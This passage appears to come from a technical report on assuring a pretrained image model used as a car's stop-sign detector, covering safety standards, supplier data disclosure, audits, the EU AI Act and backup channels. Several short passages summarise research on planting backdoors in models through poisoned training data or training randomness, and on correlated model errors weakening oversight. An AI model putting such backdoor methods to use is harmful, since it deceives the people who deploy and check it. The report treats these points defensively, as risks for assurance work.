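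The difficulty starts even earlier for a general vision model, because nobody can write its specification. Without its output layer, ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers. No engineer can say what the 700th number should be for a stop sign in the rain, so no test can show that it is wrong. The output can be checked against correct answers only after the integrator adds an output layer and trains it to detect signs. By then the integrator is qualifying its own detector, using the same verification tests that AMLAS requires in stage 5.

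Measures of test coverage don't transfer well either. For conventional code, engineers count how many statements and branches their tests run. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), points out that many learned algorithms, including neural networks, perform the same computation whatever the input. Testing the detector on a single photograph could therefore run nearly every line of its code and give almost complete coverage. Some researchers instead count the artificial neurons that respond during testing, but the club does not regard this as equivalent to code coverage.

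Because the network's computation is fixed, its longest running time is no harder to establish than that of ordinary software. The integrator can also qualify the conventional code that loads and runs the network. Adelard mentions static analysis, which examines code without running it, as a way to prove that this code has no run-time errors. Qualification can cover much of the software around the weights, but it provides no evidence about what the weights contain.

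### Credit for earlier use

A component with a long and well-recorded history of use may need less evidence of other kinds. ISO 26262 calls an argument based on this history "proven in use". The component must be essentially unchanged, its earlier use must be similar to the new one, and someone must have kept track of incidents it caused that could have endangered people.

The amount of history the standard requires depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. For ASIL D, the most demanding, the target is fewer than one such incident in a billion hours. Showing this with 70% confidence takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, which agrees with the zero-failure rule, since −ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹. ASIL B and C require a tenth as many hours.

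If a million cars each ran the same detector for an hour a day, they would collect enough history for ASIL B or C in 120 days and for ASIL D in about 1,200 days, or more than three years. A supplier that released a new version every six months would never collect enough for ASIL D on any single version. Combining the histories of several versions would require an argument that the changes between them did not matter, but Adelard expects that in most cases any change to the training inputs, even the order of the data, will require complete revalidation.

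Many popular pretrained models have had far more use than this, but in settings where errors that matter for safety can go unreported. A photo-search service might have run a vision model for billions of hours, but a user whose search misses one picture of a stop sign will probably never notice, and would have no reason to report it as a safety incident. Even in cars, a driver who sees the sign and brakes may not report that the detector missed it. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the detector is reliable unless the cars also logged how many signs they passed and in what weather.

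The Safety Critical Systems Club likens the controlled collection of training data to the aviation industry's use of product service history. Adelard proposes judging datasets by the principles that already apply to evidence from prior use: relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. This comparison does not help an integrator whose supplier has not disclosed the dataset. An assessor would give little credit to a service record of unknown origin with an unknown number of missing entries, and the same applies to the supplier's photographs.

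Earlier use can still support the choice of technology. Adelard accepts that confidence in the technology may increase if developers adapted it from a model that had succeeded at similar tasks. Such success can justify choosing a ResNet over an untried design, but it gives no reason to believe that the ResNet will find signs in fog.

### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 comes closest to the integrator's situation because it is designed to handle missing records. Its term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, covers generally available software not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer may use SOUP if it controls the software in other ways. The table takes the main duties for software that could injure someone and applies them to a stop-sign detector built on ResNet-50. This is only an analogy, because IEC 62304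 does not apply to cars.

| Duty under IEC 62304 | Result for the detector |
|---|---|
| Identify the item, its maker and its exact version | Easy, since a checksum identifies the file of weights |
| State the function and performance that the product needs from it | Possible only for the whole detector, such as a mean average precision of 0.90 |
| State the hardware and software that it needs | Easy |
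| Review the maker's published list of faults | Usually nothing to review |
| Analyse the hazards that its failure could cause | Possible: missed signs and false ones |
| Plan for updates | Possible, but each new version needs a full set of tests |

None of the duties in the rules for bought-in software concerns training data. For a conventional database, the list of known faults partly makes up for the missing development records, since thousands of users have found errors and the maker has described when each one occurs. A pretrained model has no comparable list, because its maker could report that it often misreads faded signs but could not say exactly which signs it misreads.

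St John Lynch and colleagues conclude that the SOUP rules do not adequately cover the risks of pretrained models, which currently need no more control than a bought-in programming interface or development tool. They also found confusion about whether the rules apply when they quizzed 44 people at a medical-device security conference in Boston in October 2025. When asked how to classify a pretrained model, 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". Thirty per cent used such models in their products, and 9% were not sure whether they did. The sample was small and came from one event, but a manufacturer that does not recognise a model as SOUP may not carry out even the basic duties in the table.

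St John Lynch and colleagues recommend a worst-case approach to verification and validation if the source data are unavailable. They do not define it in detail, but for the stop-sign detector it could mean not counting the supplier's photographs towards any listed condition and relying on the zero-failure rule alone.

### Aviation guidance and drafts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed reused models in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Before reusing a trained model, an applicant should compare its intended behaviour, operational design domain and performance with those of the new application, and check that adequate technical documentation is available. For an off-the-shelf model, the applicant should also analyse any functions the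 new product will not use and prepare to deactivate them.

Comparing the operating domains would reveal much of the mismatch between web photographs and British roads, if the documentation describes the photographs. Deactivation is a sensible precaution for conventional software, where an engineer can disable a menu or a block of code, but it is much harder to apply to a neural network. For example, removing ResNet-50's output layer would not remove inherited responses such as the one to chain-link patterns.

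EASA has since moved towards binding rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a further proposal planned for 2026 would apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the data are representative. EASA considers that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. The paper does not discuss how an applicant should answer if another company selected the data.

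EASA accepts that an AI tool an approved organisation uses in its work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could use a pretrained model to label images if people then checked every label. This would not work for the stop-sign detector itself, because nobody checks its output for each frame while the car is moving.

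The aviation industry's joint standard on machine learning (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States) is not yet available. An August 2025 presentation of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027. No title on the committee's list mentions pretrained models, though the use cases could include one.

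### Medical regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers using a pretrained model name the pretraining dataset and explain how they obtained the model. A reviewer could look at the images if the answer were "ImageNet", but would learn very little from "licensed and public web data". An appendix contains a model card, a short standard description of a model, but St John Lynch and colleagues report that manufacturers do not widely understand how to use one.

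The draft left the supplier's duties unclear, and the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, asked the FDA to clarify them. The association wanted to exempt developers of foundation models from the quality rules for medical devices. The exemption would leave the device manufacturer responsible for evidence that only the supplier holds. St John Lynch and colleagues argue that a manufacturer's ordinary quality management system is not enough for this without further guidance.

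China's medical regulator went further in 2024 and issued YY/T 1833.5, a standard specifically for pretrained models in medical devices. St John Lynch and colleagues compared their own checklist with it and added some of its guidance. The resulting checklist covers the amount, type and quality of the training data, the criteria for selecting them, the source of the labels, the original task and the model's performance on that task. A supplier that provided all this information would give the integrator much of the missing data generation log. The checklist is less useful for finding gaps in combinations of conditions, because a supplier could describe its data accurately without counting the examples of a particular combination, such as stop signs in fog.

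St John Lynch and colleagues found no comparable project at the International Electrotechnical Commission or the European standards bodies. They suggest publishing their checklist as a technical report, which would guide manufacturers without binding them.

### Nuclear and cross-sector advice

Adelard takes the most explicit position on when a pretrained model is acceptable. British safety law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so they may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adelard considers that a fine-tuned pretrained model may meet this test in many applications, particularly lower-hazard ones where the risk does not justify the data and work needed to build an equally good model from scratch. It recognises that these models often lack provenance for their code or training data and may contain backdoors.

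Adelard's acceptance is on the condition that "sufficient detail of the training data and ODD should be available" to show that the data are relevant to the application, in addition to the usual measures for third-party components. Adelard does not define "sufficient". A description of ImageNet might be enough for a camera that sorts maintenance photographs, where a person checks the result. On a strict reading, a model whose training data are entirely undisclosed would fail the condition even for that use. The report is advice to the Office for Nuclear Regulation and does not set the regulator's policy.

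The Safety Critical Systems Club is less demanding about pretraining data. Under its 2022 objectives, an assurance argument should discuss the nature of any pretrained network, including the possibility of a backdoor or other undesirable behaviour. The club warns that it will be difficult to make a compelling argument if developers cannot adequately define the source of their data. It also suggests that a system for recognising British traffic signs could be more robust if it were trained on European and worldwide signs as well.

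The club also gives some credit for a supplier's tests, which may provide considerable confidence if they closely match the intended operating domain, but little if the domains differ significantly. This is sensible for a road-sign detector that has already passed its supplier's tests on British roads, but it offers almost nothing for a model tested on household objects. The club says its objectives are not yet proven through use and its examples are illustrations rather than preferred methods.

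ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification on AI and functional safety for all industries, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples. The scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance includes AI inside a safety function and conventional technology that keeps an AI system safe, but does not mention pretrained models or their suppliers.

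| Source | Pretraining data | Substitute or other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Silent | Requirements, risk analysis and control of versions | In force |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Adequate technical documentation | Comparison of behaviour, operating domain and performance | Guidance, under revision |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Draft |
| FDA | Name of the dataset | Explanation of how the manufacturer obtained the model | Draft guidance of 2025 |
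| Adelard | Enough detail to show relevance | None in place of that detail | Advice to a regulator |
| Safety Critical Systems Club | Discussion of the network's nature | Earlier tests in a similar domain | Voluntary objectives |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Silent in its published scope | Conventional technology around the AI | In development |

An integrator that uses ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet could answer most of these requests from public sources. If the training data were undisclosed, the integrator could still complete the SOUP duties and run its own tests, but it would need the supplier's help to name the dataset for the FDA or meet Adelard's condition.

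## Obtaining training-data evidence from the supplier

A supplier that keeps its training photographs private can still describe them, answer questions about them or let somebody else inspect them. This evidence can only reduce the integrator's uncertainty, because it cannot change why the supplier collected the data or undo the data's effect on the model's weights. Its value depends on which claim in the data argument it supports and on whom the integrator has to trust.

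### Model cards and datasheets

Model cards usually cover a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limitations. Datasheets describe datasets, including who collected them and how. Suppliers of large models already publish such documents. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, report that companies widely use the model-card template from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that OpenAI issued a longer "system card" for GPT-4.

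A precise datasheet could support the relevance claim (G3.4). If a supplier states that all its photographs came from dashboard cameras in Britain, the integrator has some reason to expect that they show British signs seen from a car. Published descriptions can be much vaguer. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the pretraining data as publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from others. An integrator who checked a description like that against DR1 to DR5 would learn nothing about the cameras, the countries the signs came from, the accuracy of the boxes, the number of each sign or the weather.

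Powell and Oswald also note that suppliers tend to use a card to promote their product instead of setting out its limitations, that templates typically do not separate claims from evidence, and that nothing in the method forces a supplier to be open. In a GSN diagram, a statement taken from a card therefore belongs in an assumption oval until the integrator has evidence for it.

### Bills of materials

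A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and makers. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, also have fields for models and datasets. In simplified form, a list for the stop-sign detector might look like this:

```
Stop-sign detector 1.3                     integrator
 ├── General vision model 2.0              supplier A, checksum
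 │     ├── Image encoder 1.1               supplier B, checksum
 │     └── Web photographs, March 2024     supplier A, checksum
 └── British road images, release 7        integrator, checksum
```

The integrator can see from the line for supplier B that some of the weights came from a company it has never dealt with. The checksums change if anyone alters a file, so the integrator would be able to detect that a supplier had trained its next version on different photographs. A bill of materials therefore supports traceability and a small part of the data generation log.

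A list of training datasets remains practical for a large model because its length depends on the number of datasets, not the number of images. This also means that one line can cover a billion photographs without describing what they show. The integrator also has to trust that the supplier has listed every dataset.

### Coverage queries

Completeness (G3.5) and balance (G3.7) need more specific evidence. An integrator could ask the supplier how many of its training images show a stop sign in fog.

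The supplier may not know how many of its training images show a stop sign in fog, because a web collection is unlikely to have labels for fog. Suppose the collection has a billion photographs, of which 2,000 show a stop sign in fog. A random sample of 10,000 photographs would have a 98% chance of containing none of them. An automatic classifier might find 90% of them and wrongly flag one in 10,000 of the other photographs. It would flag 1,800 correct images and about 100,000 wrong ones, so the raw count would be more than 50 times the true number.

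Staff would have to check the flagged images. In a random sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about 18 that really showed a foggy stop sign. That would put the total among all the flagged images between about 1,100 and 2,900. To estimate the number in the whole collection, the supplier would also need to know how many such images the classifier misses.

For DR5, the supplier's staff can stop searching for a combination once they have found enough examples, whereas DR4 requires a reliable count for every sign. DR5 still involves up to 1,728 searches, and those for the rarest combinations will produce the most false alarms for each correct image.

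Both companies also need to define the terms in a query the same way, for example fog as visibility below 200 metres. The count should cover the images as used in training, because the supplier may have filtered some out and repeated others. The integrator can ask to see a few examples behind each answer, but otherwise has to trust the supplier and its search tools.

### Auditors with access to the data

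An independent auditor could run the same searches on the supplier's premises and report only the results. Powell and Oswald suggest contract clauses that allow audits and spot checks, if necessary through escrow, in which a neutral party holds the confidential material. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, also proposes a trusted third party for information too sensitive to give the integrator, such as details of where the data came from.

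An auditor could also check the labels. If 299 randomly chosen boxes were all correct, the auditor could use the zero-failure rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The auditor could search the photographs for near copies of the integrator's verification images, without the integrator having to give the supplier its private test set. Filtering records might show whether the supplier had removed dark or foggy pictures.

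Researchers have audited large collections that were already public. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers there were looking for illegal content, which is a different task from counting combinations of rain, glare and damage. An audit of a private collection also needs the supplier's consent.

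Even a careful auditor sees only the data that the supplier provides. The supplier might retrieve the wrong version by mistake, or leave out a source because it is worried about copyright.

### Proving which data the supplier used

Cryptography can make such a substitution harder. Before training, the supplier computes a fingerprint of every image, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. It then publishes that final fingerprint. If anyone later changes an image, the collection will no longer match the published fingerprint. The supplier can prove that a particular image belongs to a collection of a billion by revealing only about 30 intermediate fingerprints.

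This fixes the contents of the collection, but the supplier could still have trained the model on something else. Repeating parts of the training can help connect the data to the weights. The supplier saves the model at, say, 1,000 points, along with the order of the data and the random numbers it used. The auditor picks 100 intervals at random, repeats the training in each and compares the results with the saved model. If the supplier had used undeclared data in ten intervals, the auditor would have about a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. With a single such interval, the chance would be only 10%. One interval may be enough for an attacker, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful attacker might hide a change among them.

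Alternatively, a chip with protected hardware can sign a record of which program ran, on which data, and which weights resulted. The integrator then has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust by proving mathematically that training on the committed data produced these weights, while revealing nothing else about the data. Producing such a proof generally takes far more computation than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for a large model.

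These proofs do not show how many foggy images the training data contains. They become useful once an auditor has counted the foggy images in the same committed collection. They also need to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can use those numbers to hide a backdoor while training on exactly the data it promised.

| Evidence | What it could support | Whom or what the integrator must trust | Use with large models |
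|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or datasheet | Relevance, in outline | The supplier | Common for model and system cards |
| Bill of materials | Traceability | The supplier | Practical, but with little detail |
| Coverage query | Completeness, and balance if the counts are accurate | The supplier and its search tools | Requires a search of the whole collection |
| Auditor | All four data properties and parts of the log | The auditor, and the supplier to produce the right data | Precedents for public collections |
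| Repeated training | The link from data to weights | The auditor | Costs a share of the original training |
| Protected hardware | The link from data to weights | The chip's maker | Requires the supplier to train on such hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The link from data to weights | The cryptography and its implementation | Very expensive |

Of the options in the table, an auditor who can answer coverage queries would probably be the most useful to most integrators. The proofs guard against a dishonest supplier, but the usual problem is that nobody has counted how many training examples cover a given condition, such as stop signs in fog.

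### Why suppliers withhold data

Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One government interviewee called data provenance the "biggest issue" for third-party AI. According to Powell and Oswald, suppliers are reluctant to share this information because of trade secrecy, commercial intellectual property and concerns about copyright.

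Schnurr also cites the cost of answering broad or speculative requests from many customers, and the risk that attackers could exploit information about a model's weaknesses. Some companies cannot answer because they lack the information themselves. For example, a firm that sells a camera unit built on another company's model may know as little about the training photographs as the carmaker does.

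These reasons do not justify withholding every kind of evidence. A supplier worried about copyright has reason to conceal its sources, but a rightsholder would learn almost nothing from the number of images showing stop signs in fog. Using an auditor can protect trade secrets, and a standard set of questions for all road-vehicle customers would spread the cost. If the supplier kept no records, however, someone has to examine the images, and the integrator may have to pay for it.

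### What the EU AI Act requires of model suppliers

The European Union's AI Act requires some suppliers to disclose information about their data. Its duties for suppliers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act also covers suppliers outside the EU that place their models on the EU market (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

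The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current wording of the main duties. Article 53(1)(b) requires a supplier to give companies that intend to build its model into an AI system enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act themselves. This duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. The supplier must provide information on the data used for training, testing and validation, including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Annex XII does not mention coverage of operating conditions. Regulators can also ask for the number of data points and their scope and main characteristics, which are on the corresponding list in Annex XI. An integrator could argue that it needs similar detail to meet its own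 obligations, but the supplier could reply that the detail is a trade secret.

Article 53(1)(d) separately requires a public summary of the training content. Suppliers must use a template that the Commission issued in 2025, which Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes as a request for high-level information. The template covers the main datasets and the web domains that the supplier scraped most. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lists helping rightsholders find out whether a supplier used their work as one purpose of the summary. A list of domains serves that purpose well, but an engineer checking whether the training data covers fog needs different information.

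| Data requirement | What Annex XII information and the public summary might reveal | What the integrator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images like those from the vehicle's camera | That the data include web photographs | Viewpoints, resolutions and cameras |
| DR2: only signs that British roads use | Domains or datasets that suggest certain countries | The countries whose signs appear |
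| DR3: boxes that enclose the whole sign | How the supplier cleaned or labelled the data | The rate of labelling errors |
| DR4: equal numbers of every sign | The approximate size of the collection | A count for each sign |
| DR5: every viable combination of conditions | Almost nothing | A search for each combination |

Many image-recognition models may fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, an indicative test for a general-purpose model is whether it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. ResNet-50 meets neither condition. The guidelines also cover companies that modify a general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that such a company takes on the supplier's role only in some cases. The indicative threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, and fine-tuning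 on tens of thousands of road images should fall far below it.

Article 53(2) exempts a supplier from preparing the Annex XII information if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on usage. The supplier must still publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

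### Agreements and data rules for high-risk systems

The Act imposes further duties when an integrator builds a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those for listed sensitive uses, such as managing road traffic, and safety components of certain regulated products. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, Article 25(4) requires the integrator and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, so the duty also covers models that are not general-purpose.

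Schnurr argues that a supplier should have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific obligation, and that integrators should be able to ask for more about components that affect the system's risks more. By this test, asking how many training images show stop signs in fog seems reasonable, because the pretrained weights affect every detection. The supplier could still object that Article 25(4) refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and that suppliers do not normally count such images.

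Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. This would protect small software firms from unexpected obligations, but it would also let a supplier avoid questions about its data by refusing the customers who most need answers. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models, is among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series, although Schnurr states that the views are his own.

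Suppliers who publish components under an open-source licence do not need a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An open general-purpose model could therefore be exempt from Annex XII and still fall under Article 25(4). Someone who only downloads the weights probably has no contract of the kind Schnurr has in mind, so on his reading the supplier would owe that person no further help.

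Article 25(2) covers a related case, in which a company turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must share technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, where relevant. This is close to the supplier safety analysis that McDermid and colleagues wanted. But the duty applies to complete AI systems, and a provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use.

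Under Article 10, training, validation and testing datasets must be relevant, representative and free of errors, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Schnurr adds completeness to the list and explains that the law requires these qualities to the greatest extent possible. The list closely resembles AMLAS's four properties, so an integrator faces much the same difficulty with a supplier's photographs.

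Under Article 10(6), the data rules apply only to the testing datasets if developers do not use techniques that involve training AI models. An integrator that fine-tunes a detector cannot use this exception. One that installs a detector unchanged seems to have only a weak claim to it, because the detector is still a trained model even if the integrator did not train it. Schnurr likewise expects suppliers to share information under Article 10 about their training datasets, including known gaps and measures of quality where these exist.

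### Postponed duties and road vehicles

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new start dates for these duties are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even after 2028, these duties largely don't apply to cars that need type approval, the official authorisation to sell a vehicle model. The Act leaves those cars to the EU's vehicle legislation, but lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules on AI in vehicles. A carmaker therefore can't rely directly on Article 10 or Article 25(4) to obtain data about its stop-sign detector, although a company that used the same vision model as a safety component in road-traffic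 management could rely on them.

Suppliers of general-purpose models have the same duties whether or not the customer makes cars. A carmaker can read the public summary, and the supplier should already have the Annex XII information unless an exemption applies. The carmaker needs a contract to obtain anything more specific.

### The CETaS proposal

Powell and Oswald's report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, explains how British national security bodies that buy AI from industry might set up such a contract. The customer and supplier would fill in a system card together, and the completed card would serve as the assurance case. The card has six parts: a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for later reviews.

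The supply-chain part covers which organisation carried out each stage of development, what training data the supplier used, where the data came from, how they have changed, and whether anyone has audited them. Site visits and supplier questionnaires can provide further evidence. Separate guidance would help suppliers back up their claims, and people with technical, legal and ethical expertise would review the result.

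Powell and Oswald recognised that structured arguments like those in AMLAS put more pressure on suppliers to support each claim, but worried that such arguments were laborious to write and hard to compare. A standard card makes it easier to see which supplier left a box empty. For the stop-sign detector, though, the integrator would have to add the questions that follow from DR1 to DR5, because the card has questions about the origin of the data but not about coverage. The report tests the method only on hypothetical cases and recommends trials on real ones.

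If a supplier refuses to answer, the customer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Powell and Oswald ask whether failure to reveal the source of training data should be a red flag in defence and security, but leave the customer to set the threshold. They suggest that contractual warranties might sometimes compensate for missing information. A warranty can establish who pays after an accident, but it is not evidence that the detector will find a sign in fog.

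The integrator should negotiate before it chooses a model, while it can still go elsewhere. A carmaker could ask every bidder for a fixed model version, a bill of materials, answers to a short list of coverage queries, and access for an auditor who can check those answers and search for copies of the verification images. The contract should also require notice whenever the supplier changes the training data. A large manufacturer has a reasonable chance of getting these terms for a detector made for roads, but a small company that downloads a free general-purpose model will usually have to work with whatever the supplier has published.

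## Reducing how much safety depends on the model

An integrator that can't get enough evidence about a model can design the product so that less evidence is needed. For the stop-sign detector, the integrator would apply the safety requirement to the whole vehicle, which must not pass a stop sign without stopping. The detector is then one of several parts that help meet the requirement, so the safety case can rely on a weaker claim about the detector.

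### Guards and backups

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to assure a system that contains learned components. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning and examination. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, developers place little trust in the component and surround it with simpler "guards" that check its behaviour while the system runs and step in when it becomes unsafe. If the last guard is conventional software, engineers can assure it in the ordinary way. This approach closely resembles older methods for bought-in software of uncertain pedigree.

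Nuclear power stations often have three such layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the first two fail. Only the shutdown system carries strong assurance. The limitation system is still useful because it makes disruptive, expensive emergency shutdowns less frequent. Habli and colleagues at York also make the argument about a model part of a larger argument about the system, which covers redundancy, diversity, monitoring and human oversight.

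Guards work best when they don't have to interpret a scene. If an AI system flies a drone, conventional navigation can detect when the drone leaves its permitted airspace, and conventional guidance can bring it back. A guard against missed stop signs has to detect the signs itself, which is the same task the AI detector performs. Automatic emergency braking is a poor substitute because it reacts to obstacles, not signs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections, which a missed stop sign could easily cause.

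A digital map of known stop signs, combined with satellite positioning, might do better. The car would slow down whenever the map showed a sign that the detector had not reported. The map would be unaffected by fog but would lack new and temporary signs.

### The value of an independent check

Suppose the vehicle may miss at most 0.001% of stop signs, and the map catches 99% of the signs that the detector misses. The detector can then miss 0.1% of signs, because 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%. Its target is 100 times less strict, so the zero-failure rule requires about 3,000 approaches instead of 300,000.

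The integrator also has to show that the map catches 99% of the detector's misses. Under the same rule, that takes 299 misses, and the map must catch all of them. A detector that misses 0.1% of signs would need about 299,000 approaches to produce that many misses, so the integrator would save almost nothing by testing this way.

The integrator could instead test the map on 299 ordinary signs. This assumes that the map and the detector fail independently, so that the map is as reliable for the signs the detector misses as for the others. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate this independence, although they accept that engineers can establish modest confidence in it and can find evidence that it is absent.

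### Failures that both channels share

Let m be the detector's miss rate and s the share of its misses that the map is certain to miss too. If the map catches 99% of the rest, the vehicle's miss rate is:

m × (s + (1 − s) × 0.01)

| Share of the detector's misses that the map is certain to miss | Vehicle's miss rate if the detector misses 0.1% | Detector's target if the vehicle may miss 0.001% | How far the map relaxes the target |
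|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.002% | 0.05% | 50 times |
| 5% | 0.006% | 0.017% | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.011% | 0.009% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.051% | 0.002% | 2 times |

If the map shares the model's failure in one out of 100 misses, the benefit halves. Improving the map on the remaining misses hardly helps. If 10% of failures are shared, a map that caught all the others would still relax the target only tenfold.

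Roadworks could cause the map and the detector to fail together. The map would lack a temporary stop sign, and the detector might have inherited an unusual response to the fencing around the sign. The map's maker may also have used a pretrained vision model to find signs in street photographs, so the map could omit the same signs the detector misses.

### How often detectors fail together

A second camera-based detector could find new signs that the map lacks, but it is more likely than the map to share the first detector's failures. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven detectors on images from a driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs. For each pair, they report the average share of objects that both detectors got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. Half the sum of these two figures is the pair's average error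 rate, from which one can calculate how much of the error is shared.

| Pair | Both wrong | Average error rate | Share of errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from the same family | 14.5% | 18.8% | 77% |
| FCOS and SSD, with different designs | 7.1% | 19.6% | 36% |

These are the highest and lowest shares among the 21 pairs. Even at 36%, a second detector that caught 99% of the remaining misses would relax the first detector's target by less than a factor of three. The figures include false detections and cover many kinds of object in one simulated town, so they are not estimates for stop signs.

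Adding cameras helped less than adding a different detector. One detector with five cameras got 9.7% of objects wrong in all five views. Two different detectors sharing one camera both got the same 9.6% of objects wrong.

A second detector helps only if the car responds when either one reports a sign. Two detectors that each only just met SR2's limit of 1% false detections per frame could then have a combined rate of almost 2%. Combining channels can also cause new failures. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, in which the car's sensors first detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact. The system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other categories, so it never determined where she was going.

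### Shared training data

Missing training data can cause failures in every model trained on the same collection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a rare group that makes up a proportion p of all cases. A random sample of n cases contains none of the group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one image in 100,000 shows a damaged stop sign in heavy rain at night, a random collection of 100,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing none. Two detectors trained on that collection therefore have the same 37% chance of both lacking examples. If each is trained on its own independent collection of that size, the chance is about 14%.

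Cohen and colleagues explain that retraining on the same data with new random numbers does little to reduce the risk of this kind of failure, and that reducing it generally takes more data. Their results are theoretical and describe the worst case, but they are a good reason not to treat two detectors built on one supplier's model as independent, since both depend on the same pretraining data.

Recent measurements on language models support the same caution. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different language models acting as judges. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges trained from the same base model that differed only in training seed. When two channels have equal and low failure rates, the correlation between their failures is roughly the share of failures they have in common. If stop-sign detectors behaved similarly,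 adding a second one would relax the first one's target about fourfold at best, and less than threefold if both had the same base model.

Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between three suppliers' models on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula used earlier for video frames, the three are worth about 1.2 independent models.
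- In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two suppliers' models with no publicly stated relationship. On one benchmark, they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The last of these also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). An integrator that buys the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get less protection than it expects.

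Some inputs are hard for any model, so models can fail together even when shared data is not the cause. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counts 429 coincident failures among 48 versions of a program written by AI coding agents, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

The integrator can at least measure how often both detectors fail on the same difficult images, where failures are frequent enough to count. It can also check the suppliers' bills of materials for a shared image encoder or dataset. A map, a radar or a rule written by engineers is usually a better second channel, because it doesn't depend on the same kind of training.

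### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

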